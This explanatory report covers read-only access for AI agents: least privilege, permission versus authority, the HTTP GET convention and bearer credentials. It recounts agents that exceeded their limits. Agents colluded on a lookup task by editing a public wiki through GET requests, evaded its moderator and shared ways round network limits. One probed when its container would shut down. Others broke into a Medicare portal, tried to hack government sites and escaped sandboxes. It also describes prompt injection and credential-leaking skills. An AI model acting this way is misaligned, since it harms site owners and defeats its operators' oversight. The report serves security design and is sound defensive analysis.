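# Read-only access and the power of AI agents: what an agent can learn by observing, and what that lets it do

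## What read-only access means and what it leaves open

Read-only access is permission meant to let a person or program retrieve information without changing anything. An auditor with read-only access to a company's accounts can open the ledgers but cannot post an entry. Companies now give the same kind of access to AI agents, which are AI models that work towards a goal by calling software tools over many steps. How much an agent can do with this access depends on what "read-only" means in the particular system and on what else the agent would need to act on what it knows, though companies usually assume that it cannot do much.

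### Agents, tools and permissions

A language model by itself only produces text. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) describes tools as functions that a model can call to access, analyse or modify something outside itself, for example to search a marketplace or send an email. The result of each call goes back into the model's context, the text it works from, and the model then chooses its next call. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, classified 177,436 published tools as perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, or action tools, which change something directly. Measured by downloads, action tools grew from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

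A permission is what the rules of a system directly allow an agent to do. An agent gets permissions either from a user who delegates some of their own or from an operator who gives it an identity with permissions attached (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, 2026). Either way, the agent's software usually presents a credential, which is a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of the right to act.

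Credentials often cover much more than the task requires. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a user who connects a coding assistant to GitHub, a service that stores software projects in "repositories", with a token of the older, broad kind. The token gives the assistant access to every repository the user can access and roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes. To summarize the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs only two read-only tools and access to that repository. The extra access is dangerous because of prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material an agent reads, written so that the agent treats it as an instruction. In one reported case, text in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. Parkinson and colleagues judge that a token limited to reading the one repository would have prevented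 this.

The broad token violates the principle of least privilege, which holds that every program and every user should have only the privileges that the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder described the principle in their 1975 tutorial paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. These limits were meant to reduce the damage from accidents and errors, and to leave fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. In practice, accounts and programs often have far more privileges than they need. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's finding that accounts on cloud services used 1% of their permissions, and another study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more than they needed. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that a typical agent likewise has uniform access to all its tools, whether or not the task calls for them.

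Least privilege can apply to reading as well as to acting. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists several levels at which an operator can set it: which tools the agent sees, whether the current step needs the tool, what goes into the call, how much of the output returns to the model, and what a sub-agent inherits. Of these, the limits on output restrict what an agent comes to know, and operators easily overlook them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, gives the example of a calendar bot with over-broad permission, which can access everyone's meetings instead of only the requesting user's.

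### Why operators grant reading more freely than writing

Agent software generally restricts reading less than other operations. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, needs the user's approval to run shell commands or edit files, but not to read them. *Agentao* (2026) describes a program for running agents under set policies and sums up its read-only mode as "Inspection without mutation". In this mode the agent may read and search, and the program refuses everything else. Parkinson and colleagues suggest giving privileges numerical weights, where a read could count as 1, a write as 3 and an administrative change as 9.

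One reason is that a bad write does visible and sometimes permanent damage. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted an ABC News report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not approved and the assistant could not undo. The agency linked the case to its earlier warning about agents that meet a goal through a loophole, such as one that disables security updates because reboots would reduce a system's uptime. The related term reward hacking means scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend.

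The other reason is convenience. Agents look things up constantly, and checks on lookups interrupt legitimate work. Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, built a monitor that compares each tool call with a plan derived from the user's request. He tested it on logged runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads. The monitor flagged 73 legitimate calls, 32 of which only looked something up in the user's own data. Asking a human to approve each lookup would help little, because people get used to saying yes. Parkinson and colleagues mention a vendor whose users approved 93% of the permission prompts from its coding agent.

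The argument from irreversibility has a weakness, however, because reading can be irreversible too. A backup can restore a deleted file, but withdrawing an agent's permission to read a document does not remove the document's contents from the agent's context. Parkinson and colleagues account for this by marking any session in which the agent has held access to sensitive data. The mark remains after the access expires, until someone discards the context. The low weight they give reads reflects only what a read can change, and they handle confidentiality with a separate rule.

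### Three meanings of "read-only"

In ordinary use "read-only" can refer to a label, a convention or a guarantee.

People apply the label "read-only" to roles and tools. GitHub's lowest role for collaborators, for example, is called Read. In the Model Context Protocol, a widely used open standard through which agents find and call tools, a tool's author can set a marker called readOnlyHint, and the user's software may then skip its confirmation dialog. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project stresses on its blog that the marker is only a hint. A tool that carries it may still delete files, so software should not rely on the marker unless it comes from a trusted source. A role is more reliable than a hint because the system that holds the data normally enforces it, but a role determines only which operations its holder may request.

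The convention comes from HTTP, the protocol of the web, which distinguishes several kinds of request. A browser that fetches a page normally sends the kind called GET. thoughtbot, a software consultancy, quotes the standard RFC 7231 (since replaced by RFC 9110), which classifies GET as "safe" because its meaning is "essentially read-only". The sender neither requests nor expects a change on the server. The definition does not prevent a server's programmers from attaching side effects to such a request, even harmful ones, but the sender is not accountable for them. The convention therefore leaves it to the programmers to avoid side effects.

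Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary has two terms that come close to a guarantee that nothing in the world changes because of what an agent reads. Confinement means letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release the data, and complete isolation means that no information or control flows between the parties. An operator who wants this kind of guarantee for an agent runs it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to confine what runs inside it. The Model Context Protocol project similarly advises anyone who needs to be sure that a tool cannot leak data to use network controls or a sandbox, since a label cannot ensure this.

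Suppose a company lets an assistant read a shared folder. The administrator gives it the viewer role, its folder tool is marked read-only, and it fetches each document with a GET request. Even when the assistant stays within these limits, its access can have consequences that the viewer role doesn't cover. The server may log each time a document is opened and show its owner that someone has viewed it. One document may contain a link that confirms an order as soon as anything fetches it. Another may contain the password to the payroll system. An employee who asks the assistant which supplier's invoice is due may pay the supplier it names.

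### Permission, authority and reach

The viewer role does not capture the distinction between permission and authority. *Paradigm Regained*, a 2003 paper on access control by Mark Miller and Shapiro, defines a program's permissions as what it may do to the objects it can access directly. A program's authority is all the effects it can cause, whether directly or through permitted dealings with other programs. In the paper's example, a program called Alice may read a certain file and another called Bob may not, but Alice sends Bob copies of the text. Bob then has authority to read the file without having permission, because Alice may read it, may talk to him, and passes the text on.

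The same thing happens with writing. In Nicol's mailing-list thread *Permity* (2026), the computer scientist Alan Karp described a program A with permission to call a program B, which updates a database whenever A calls it. A has no permission to change the database, but it has the authority to make that update. Karp added that if B starts to behave differently, A's authority changes while its permissions stay the same. An operator's review of an agent's permissions can therefore be accurate but miss much of what the agent can cause, and it can go out of date even if nobody changes the permissions.

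Such a review does support some conclusions. Miller and Shapiro show that the arrangement of permissions puts an outer bound on authority. A program has no authority over an object unless a chain of permitted contacts connects them. If there is a chain, whether the program has authority depends on how the programs along it behave. Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016) later proposed formal definitions of these bounds in *Permission and Authority Revisited*. In the shared folder example, the chain runs through employees who read the assistant's answers. Nobody has a specification of their behaviour, so the analysis often can't settle whether the assistant has authority. Even when there is no chain, the assistant might still have influence through unintended signals between programs, which Miller and Shapiro deliberately leave out.

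Miller and Shapiro find it unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege asks for the least permission or the least authority, and they consider the difference enormous. They compare two ways of copying a file. If the copying program receives the names of two files, it has to run with access to every file its user might name. If it receives the two files already open, it needs no other access. An agent that gets a broad GitHub token and the name of one repository is like the program that receives file names. The viewer in the shared folder is a harder case because its permissions are already about as small as the job allows, but its authority may still extend to payroll if the payroll system accepts the password it has read.

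An agent's reach is the set of systems, data and people that it can actually affect or consult at a given moment. Reach is broader than authority, which covers only effects, because it includes what the agent can only look at or ask. Parkinson and colleagues use a narrower term, "effective authority", which excludes people and covers the operations that an agent can cause its deployment to perform at a given time, directly or through credentials and tool servers within its reach.

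An agent's reach can change between sessions as users add tools. The Model Context Protocol project points out that the risk of a tool for searching email depends on what else the session contains. It refers to a combination that the programmer Simon Willison named the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Read access alone can give an agent the first two.

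### From reading to effect

For read-only access to give an agent any power over events, three things have to happen. The agent reads something, it learns something from it, and there is some route from that knowledge to an effect. There are four candidates for the route:

- The read itself writes, because the system responds to the request by changing something.
- The agent finds a secret, such as a password or token, that grants access to whoever holds a copy.
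- The agent infers hidden facts from indirect signals, for instance from how long a system takes to reply. Security researchers call such an unintended signal a side channel.
- The agent gives an answer, and a person or another program acts on it.

Inference differs from the rest in that it produces only more knowledge, so it needs one of the other routes before anything changes.

A good counterargument is that knowledge changes nothing if its holder cannot act on it or pass it on. A person who memorised a whole archive but never left the room or spoke to anyone would have no effect on the world outside. Stein takes a similar view of agents. In the incidents he collects, agents were able to delete live databases or expose patient records because they had tools for irreversible actions. He describes agents without action tools as "limited in their direct impact", since they might deceive their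 users but could not act themselves. The model of access control that Miller and Shapiro defend builds in the same intuition. In that model, data gives "only information, not access", so a program that works out someone's private key has learned a number but can reach no object that it could not reach before. Everyday systems differ because they accept a password from anyone who types it, so learning the password can give access.

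Shavit designed his monitor on the same intuition. He sorted AgentDojo's 69 tools into 44 local reads (which only look at the user's own data), one external read (which fetches web pages), and 24 writes or outward actions. He let local reads through unchecked, reasoning that a read induced by an attacker does no harm unless the agent afterwards writes or sends something. With all the monitor's other checks in place, attacks succeeded at the harmful step in 2.0% of runs, the same as before, and the share of legitimate tasks that the monitor blocked fell by 7.9 percentage points.

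The unchanged 2.0% is weaker evidence than it looks. Shavit defines the harmful step as the first malicious call that is not a local read, so exempting local reads could hardly affect that figure. Attack success rose from 3.3% to 11.4% when counted from the first malicious call of any kind, because many attacks open with a read such as an email search. The monitor still caught the later harmful step in those cases. The result for the web-page tool is more informative. Fetching a page is normally considered reading, but exempting that tool too raised success at the harmful step to 5.8%, because the address an agent requests can carry data out.

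All these figures come from replayed logs of GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. When Shavit ran the newer GPT-5.2 without any defence, it followed the planted instructions in none of 20 runs, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often current agents fall for such attacks. Separately, he says the assumption about reads would fail if an attack leaked data through reads alone, or through a tool he had wrongly classed as a local read. The monitor would miss such an attack.

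## Read requests that change things

Shavit's monitor treated the tool that fetches web pages as less trusted than tools that read the user's own data, because the address an agent requests can carry information out. Fetching a page can also change data on the server, which may save or delete something in response to a request that should only retrieve a page. An agent that can reach such a server can write to it, even if the agent's operator has blocked every request officially classed as a write.

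### What makes a web request "safe"

Section 9.2.1 of RFC 9110, the current HTTP standard, classes GET and three less common request methods as safe. POST, which gives the server something to process, such as a completed form, is not classed as safe. Search engines rely on this distinction because their crawlers follow enormous numbers of links without anyone checking each one first, which would be reckless if following an ordinary link could delete a page.

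A request still counts as safe if the server logs it or charges an advertiser for the click. But some sites put the name of an action into a page's address, as some web-based editing software does. If that action changes something, the rule requires the site's owner to disable it for GET requests.

Nothing on the network enforces the convention that GET requests only retrieve data. An operator can send an agent's traffic through a proxy, a server that relays requests, and set it to refuse everything but GET. The proxy can check which method the agent used, but not what the receiving server's software will do. A GET-only rule therefore depends on the people who wrote and run every site the agent can reach to follow the convention. The convention keeps cooperative senders, such as crawlers, from making changes by accident, but it doesn't restrain a sender that is looking for a way to make them.

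### The DSEWiki case

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI was running agents on web research tasks. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, concludes that their traffic apparently went through a proxy that allowed only GET requests, except to a short list of approved domains. He calls the assumption that a GET request cannot update data "quite naïve". The assumption holds for most of the web, but an agent that can reach the whole web needs only one exception to change data.

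The Next Web's *OpenAI blocked its agents from posting* describes a timed lookup exercise that had nothing to do with hacking. In each of five rounds, agents had to find one figure about one state or country, taken from a set in random order. They had 15 minutes for the first round and 60 seconds for later ones. Many agents worked through the same list in the same order but at different speeds, so an agent that was ahead could supply answers to those behind it. One agent posted the figure 20,369 for Nevada, and another agent that got the Nevada question twenty minutes later answered it immediately.

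To share answers this way, the agents needed somewhere to write. On 11 May they began leaving test edits, mostly the word "test", on the public practice pages of wikis. On 24 May they reached DSEWiki, a dormant German wiki for software developers that runs on a variant of UseModWiki, a program about 25 years old. The program accepts edits through GET because the code library it uses to read requests presents the contents of GET and POST requests in the same form, and the wiki doesn't check which type it received. This was once a common shortcut. Willison recalls that Django, the web framework he helped create, originally had a similar feature.

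Agents posted 18,000 messages on the wiki under 3,700 self-given names over six weeks, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). One agent could post under several names, so the number of names is not a reliable count of agents. Ars Technica described the exercise as probably a test of hacking ability, but The Next Web and Willison, who drew on the same research, both describe it as web lookup. Most of the posts shared answers or links to data. Agents also tried other ways around the network limits, with some success, and posted advice about them for other agents.

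A human moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and repaired the site. Edits then rose sharply, to about 13,000 in the week from 16 June. According to The Next Web, the moderator was deleting around 100 pages a day, in alphabetical order, while the agents were creating about 400. On 19 June one agent posted a warning about the alphabetical deletions and started giving backup pages names beginning with "ZZZ" so that he would reach them last. Other agents copied it. The moderator restored the front page nine times.

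The activity stopped on 22 June, the day after addresses linked to OpenAI first appeared in the site's logs. The moderator spent another five weeks cleaning up. Willison's timeline includes one more burst of edits, on a different topic, on 1 and 2 July. No automated system had raised an alarm.

In access-control terms, the agents had permission to fetch pages, and because DSEWiki treated some fetches as edits, they also had authority to change its pages. Those pages then affected other agents' answers. The Next Web compares the wiki to shared memory for programs that were running separately. Notes stayed on the wiki after the agent that wrote them had stopped running, and any agent that could fetch the page could use them. This let agents cheat together on a task that each was supposed to do alone, which is a form of reward hacking.

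In one episode that went beyond sharing answers, an agent contacted an outside counter every few seconds, leaving a record of how long it had been running. A second agent later read the counter and calculated when the first one's container, the isolated environment it ran in, had shut down. The Next Web explained this as an attempt by the first agent to find out when it would be switched off. Such an attempt could reflect an interest in survival or a practical need to know how much time it had under a time limit, and the agent's behaviour alone doesn't show which.

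It is also unclear how so many separate agents came to use the same obscure wiki. Willison suggests that training may be responsible, because if agents that used the wiki scored better, training would have reinforced the habit, and later agents would have started with it. OpenAI had not confirmed this when he wrote. If he is right, cutting off a single run would not have removed what the model had learned from earlier ones.

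### How the posts came to light

Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published the findings and raw data on collusion.wiki on 4 September 2026. They had begun looking for other agents on the internet after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. According to The Next Web, they reasoned that an agent limited to GET requests would need a site that accepted edits through such requests and had no registration or bot filter. They then asked Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, what kinds of software can be edited through GET requests. Its answer included early wikis, and when they asked for specific programs, UseModWiki was the second wiki it listed.

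If a publicly available model could name the software when asked, OpenAI's agents may well have had the same knowledge from their training data. Willison thinks they clearly knew about the flaw and went looking for wikis that had it.

OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September and promised a framework for disclosing similar ones. Its technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion, published ten days earlier, had not mentioned the wiki. Willison quotes a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and that people inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. A spokesperson denied that the legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident.

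Researchers soon found similar posts elsewhere. Reuters reported at least 10 more sites and Fortune (2026) reported 12. Volunteers on a Discord server called Swarmchasers told reporters they had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, including a high school chemistry class's wiki, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of these finds were a handful of posts, and many had not been independently confirmed. Most of the new sites had not been tied to any company, because the volunteers could read what the agents had posted but could not tell who was running the agents. At that point OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. Helmut Leitner, who hosts six of the affected wikis, told Reuters that the company had not contacted him.

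The 18,000 posts on DSEWiki are well documented, and OpenAI has confirmed that its agents were involved, but the evidence for the other sites is weaker. The true total could be higher than any of these counts, and one researcher told Reuters, "We have no idea how much is out there."

### The Medicare statistics portal

Anyone could edit DSEWiki, so the agents' posts were a nuisance but did not breach any access control. A more serious case took place in Australia during the same weeks. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

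OpenAI had asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government body that publishes health statistics. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a portal where the public can query statistics, run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had found a way, without an account or password, to make the server carry out instructions sent through this public interface.

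The agent read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server, which it then read back. OpenAI's review found no evidence that it had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. The test file did no known damage, but it shows that an agent sent to look up figures could write to a government server.

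DSEWiki's software accepted edits by GET from everyone by design, whereas the portal had a vulnerability that turned a query into an instruction. A site's owner can fix either fault. An agent's operator will find it harder to tell them apart, because in both cases the agent is sending requests to an interface that supplies information.

OpenAI's security team found the intrusion during a retrospective review of what the company described as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and had documented it by 12 August, almost eight weeks after it happened. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed a Services Australia inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff found the message the next day and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 23 September.

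OpenAI apologised a few days later. *How we will do better for Australia* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that the company's models accessed Australian government websites in ways "they were not authorised to" during training and evaluation. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the incidents also affected New South Wales's crime statistics bureau and Victoria's health department. OpenAI classed the activity at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare differently, saying it had not met the company's threshold for disclosure because it "seemed consistent with public access".

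### Probing during routine lookups

Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI systems, judged what happened at the Institute more harshly, classifying it as an attempted hack (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026, *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*). They worked from the public records of urlquery.net, a security service that scans web addresses on request. Agents had been using the service to get around limits on their own access, and the records contained about 30,000 scans that seemed to come from agents, dated between November 2025 and September 2026.

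Most of this traffic appears to come from agents answering web search questions. In three cases, when ordinary retrieval failed, agents tried to exploit security weaknesses in the site that held the data. Cable and colleagues link two of the cases to the agents that used DSEWiki, citing shared targets, tactics and timing. A week later they published a second report, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026), which added two more sites and drew partly on records from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive.

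| Site | Dates in 2026 | Evidence of a link to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico digital library | 25–26 May | No direct link to the DSEWiki agents |
| Data USA, a public data provider | 28 May | Targets, tactics and timing match the DSEWiki agents |
| Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | Similar tactics, but no confident attribution |
| US Department of Education | 17 June | More than 10,000 requests carried a tag beginning with "oai" |
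| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | 20–21 June | Targets, tactics and timing match the DSEWiki agents |

None of these attempts appears to have succeeded. Cable and colleagues say they could see only public scans, so they cannot rule out successful attempts by other means. Their dates for the Institute are slightly later than the 19 June attempt in the Australian documents, so the two accounts may describe different attempts by agents with similar tasks. That could explain part of the disagreement with OpenAI about how serious the activity was.

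The American case shows most clearly what the agents were trying to do. They sent more than 200,000 requests to a Department of Education site that publishes civil rights data about schools. Nearly all the requests with the "oai" tag (99.6%) fit a single question from DeepSearchQA, a public Google benchmark that tests whether agents can find obscure facts. The question was which of four southern states had the highest ratio of school counsellors to students reported as victims of race-related harassment or bullying. One request in this traffic was a crude attempt to get past the site's filters. The department told reporters it had observed no effect on its services.

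Even without that request, making 200,000 requests to look up school statistics would be a strange use of a "safe" method. RFC 9110 says that reasonable use of such methods should not place an unusual burden on a server, so volume alone can take an agent outside the convention. The numbers were much smaller at the Canadian archive, where 13 of 899 requests related to divorce records from 1905 to 1911 contained an attack instead of an ordinary query.

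The earliest case about which Cable and colleagues are more confident dates from 6 March, when an agent was looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics. It tried a direct request first, then more elaborate workarounds as each attempt failed. Thousands of requests from mid-April onwards used the method it ended with, and this traffic collapsed on the same day as the activity on DSEWiki. Simpler lookups date from November 2025, but the researchers are less sure that these came from the same agents. They say the sequence is consistent with agents having learned the behaviour over one or more training runs, as Willison suggested for the wiki, but does not prove it.

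These findings establish that agents sometimes attack a site to complete a task that only requires reading, but not how often this happens. Cable and colleagues searched for suspicious traffic, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar lookups ended without probing. Since OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, the known incidents could be a very small fraction of the total and still be a serious problem for the sites affected.

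Other investigations found more of the milder behaviour. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the forensics company Asymmetric Security traced OpenAI agents to the sites of 55 organisations, including the Mayo Clinic and the International Energy Agency. Most of the data they collected was public. A volunteer's post listed in Transluce's *Incident Investigations* describes other developers' models, including MiniMax models, the GLM series and Grok 4.5, trying to get past registration and bot checks during benchmark runs, but it does not establish that any of them succeeded.

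### Read-only roles and labels

A similar problem arises in Kubernetes, software that many companies run themselves to manage programs in containers across many machines. In January 2026 the security researcher Graham Helton reported that an account with the "get" permission on a resource called nodes/proxy could run commands inside containers on the machines it could reach. Monitoring software often has this permission so that it can collect measurements. Kubernetes describes permissions with verbs such as "get" and "create", so an administrator would naturally assume that an account with only "get" permissions can only read data.

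The Kubernetes maintainers replied that the system was working as intended and would not register the problem as a vulnerability. They agreed that the permission was risky, but considered a special check for this one case brittle and the wrong design. They preferred a newer set of narrower permissions, which lets monitoring software collect its measurements without nodes/proxy. This is a reasonable engineering argument, but it offers less protection to administrators who give an AI agent every permission marked "get", believing this makes the account read-only, than to those who know what nodes/proxy covers.

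The read-only hint in the Model Context Protocol gives even less assurance, since it is only a declaration by the tool's author. Under the protocol's specification, the user's software should assume that a tool may make changes, including destructive ones, unless the author declares otherwise. The specification has a separate hint for tools that deal with an open-ended outside world, such as web search.

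Even an honest author can get the read-only hint wrong. A tool that fetches any web page by GET changes nothing on the user's computer and uses the method that the standard sets aside for retrieval, so its author has good reason to call it read-only. But if an agent points it at a wiki like DSEWiki, the tool will edit the wiki. The label's accuracy depends on the address in each call, which the author couldn't have known in advance. Software that doesn't ask the user to confirm calls to "read-only" tools would let the edit through.

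### What a stricter definition requires

To ensure that an agent's reads change nothing, an operator has to control which servers the agent can reach as well as which HTTP methods it can use. Filtering by method alone can allow writes and block reads. OpenAI's rule let through requests that edited DSEWiki, which accepted edits through GET. It also blocked agents from retrieving a figure that some of their lookup questions needed, because the data dashboard that held it responds only to POST, as The Next Web notes.

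An allow-list is the mildest alternative. The operator chooses the sites an agent may contact, ideally after checking how each one handles requests, and blocks the rest. This would have kept the agents away from DSEWiki. It might not have protected the Medicare portal, because an operator could easily have approved it as an official source of spending data. An allow-list also makes a research agent much less useful, since users often want it to find sources they don't already know about.

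Cached copies provide a stronger guarantee. The agent receives a version of the page that the operator saved earlier, so its request never reaches the original server and cannot change anything there. But saved pages go out of date, and many sites produce pages only in response to a specific query. To support the question about school counsellors, for example, a cache would need to hold the right combination of state, year and measure from the Department of Education's database. Someone would have to predict that question or save a very large number of combinations.

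OpenAI has accepted these drawbacks for training. In its apology to Australia, the company said that it had blocked live internet access in the research environments involved and now served web content from a cache. By late October the change covered all training of its most advanced models, according to *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) and *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026). Another incident, in which a model had reached the internet, prompted the expansion.

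Removing access to the live web did not fully isolate the agents. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes using the company's strongest models to attack the new barriers. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate across tasks that were supposed to be isolated. The last of these is the closest to DSEWiki. Agents on separate tasks can exchange messages through anything that one can alter and another can read, which might be part of the operator's own infrastructure. To prevent this, an operator has to look for shared, changeable components inside the sandbox as well as outside it.

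By November OpenAI was testing its containment continually. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes frontier training with no live internet access, in environments that the company's strongest models keep trying to break out of. A central system can also stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That would limit how long a leak lasts, but only once someone notices it, and in the Medicare case that took weeks.

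These measures apply to research and training. OpenAI points out that those settings differ from how customers use its released models, and many customers could not work from a stored copy of the web. An assistant that checks today's train times or the current price of a part needs the live site. Its operator can reduce the risk by using an allow-list and logging the agent's requests, but still relies on the owners of the approved sites to make sure that a request to read does nothing else.

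## Credentials that work for whoever reads them

An operator who checks how each approved site handles requests can be fairly confident that an agent's reads will change nothing on those sites. But the agent may come across a password or an access token while reading, perhaps in a project file, a chat message or a program's output. If the service behind the token accepts it from anyone, the agent gains every right the token carries, even though nobody has changed the agent's permissions.

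### Bearer credentials

A bearer credential works for anyone who holds a copy of it. The usual kind on the web is the bearer token of OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorise a program to use another service without giving the program their password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that any party in possession can use "in any way that any other party in possession of it can". The party does not have to prove that it also holds a cryptographic key.

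The service refuses a token that has expired, that the issuer has revoked, or whose scope (the resources and operations it includes) does not cover the request. A copy passes these checks just as the original does, because none of them tests who sent it. When someone reads a token and uses the copy, the file system that holds the token can therefore log a read, while the service that accepts it logs an authorised request from the token's rightful owner.

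Some credentials work for whoever reads them, so standards writers have long treated read access to the files that contain them as a threat. Jones and Hardt advise against putting tokens in web addresses, since servers are very likely to log the addresses. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, the current guidance from the internet standards body IETF, covers an attacker who has just "read-only access to web server logs" but could reuse any tokens recorded there. It forbids servers to store tokens in plain text.

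An agent behind a proxy that allows only GET requests can still use a token it finds. It can attach the token to a GET request and retrieve data that it could not see before, although the proxy may block most changes.

### Credentials bound to a machine or a task

A service can make copies of a token much less useful by binding the token to one holder. Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, describe a way to do this with a public and private cryptographic key pair. The program that will use the token, called the client, creates the keys, and the issuer ties the token to the public one. For each request, the client uses the private key to sign a short statement containing the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token. The server refuses requests without a matching signature, which someone who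 has copied only the token cannot produce.

An issuer can also limit a token to one task by restricting it to a single server, a few operations or a few minutes. If it is still a bearer token, anyone with a copy can use it, but only within those limits. Short-lived tokens usually depend on a longer-lived secret, the refresh token, which the client exchanges for new access tokens. According to the IETF guidance, refresh tokens are attractive targets because each represents all the access the user granted to that client.

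Binding a credential to a key protects better against a thief who uses the copied credential elsewhere than against an agent running on the machine that holds the key. Fett and colleagues acknowledge that malicious code inside a browser-based client can have the client's own key sign its requests. They leave that case out of scope because they see no feasible defence at that level except keeping such code out. A coding agent in a developer's terminal is in a similar position, because it may be able to run the program that uses the private key even if it can't copy the key.

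### Ambient authority and coding agents

Programs on a personal computer normally have ambient authority, meaning they inherit every right of the account they run under. To open a file, a program only has to name it. The operating system checks which account the program runs under, but not whether the task requires that file. Miller and Shapiro's copying program works this way when it receives file names instead of open files.

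The main alternative is a capability system, in which a program can use only the objects that someone has specifically given it. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) reject the common belief that capability systems and ordinary access lists are formally equivalent, which they argue hides the advantages of capabilities.

Coding agents usually have ambient authority because developers run them in their own terminals, under their own accounts. An agent has to compile code, run tests and install software, and running it under the developer's account is the easiest way to allow that. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines "skills", add-on packages of written instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. Many skills run directly on the user's machine with the same rights as the agent, so they can use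 the machine's network connection and read its configuration files and environment variables, which developers commonly use to pass keys to programs. Nobody authorises each credential separately. Tools that run in a cloud sandbox, or behind a server that checks every call, do not inherit these rights.

Ambient authority becomes a more serious problem when an agent can read bearer credentials. An operating system can confine an account to one developer's files, but those files may contain tokens for cloud servers or payment services that the operating system doesn't control. Claude Code's default of reading files without asking is sensible when the files contain only code and text, but harder to defend when one of them contains a key to the company's live systems.

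### How many secrets there are to read

The most widely quoted count comes from GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), which reports 28,649,024 new secrets in public GitHub commits (saved sets of changes to a project) during 2025, up 34% on the previous year. GitGuardian sells secret detection, so it benefits from alarming numbers. It puts the number of public commits that year at about 1.94 billion, or roughly 68 for every new secret.

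The growth rate is less certain than the rough scale. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) quotes the previous year's edition, which counted 23,770,171 secrets for 2024. The new edition's chart shows 21 million for the same year. The older figure would make the rise in 2025 about a fifth instead of a third. Kenney and colleagues caution that the total depends on what the company's detectors cover and how it removes duplicates, and that a detected secret may no longer have worked.

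A company's agents do most of their reading outside public code. Internal repositories are closer to what they read, and 32.2% of these contain at least one secret written into the code, compared with 5.6% of public ones, according to GitGuardian figures in Briefly's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*. About 28% of the incidents in GitGuardian's data began outside repositories, in collaboration and productivity tools, which an office assistant searches. GitGuardian also found 24,008 different secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, which it blames on setup instructions that have users put credentials there.

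AI tools may be adding to the number of leaked credentials. About 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code's help leaked secrets, twice the baseline, though GitGuardian notes that the user may have ignored a warning or asked to include the secret. Owners are slow to cancel leaked secrets, and 64% of the valid ones from 2022 were still active in 2026.

Chen and colleagues, who had no detection service to sell, studied software made for agents. They drew a random sample of 17,022 skills from the 170,226 on the marketplace SkillsMP in February 2026. Searching the sample for credential-related terms and risky handling left 3,156 candidates. They ran each candidate with Claude Code in an isolated container with fake credentials, three times under normal conditions and three times with prompt injections in the material it processed. Three reviewers examined the 1,427 skills that behaved suspiciously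 and confirmed leaks in 520, or 3.1% of the sample. They judged 437 of these careless and 83 malicious.

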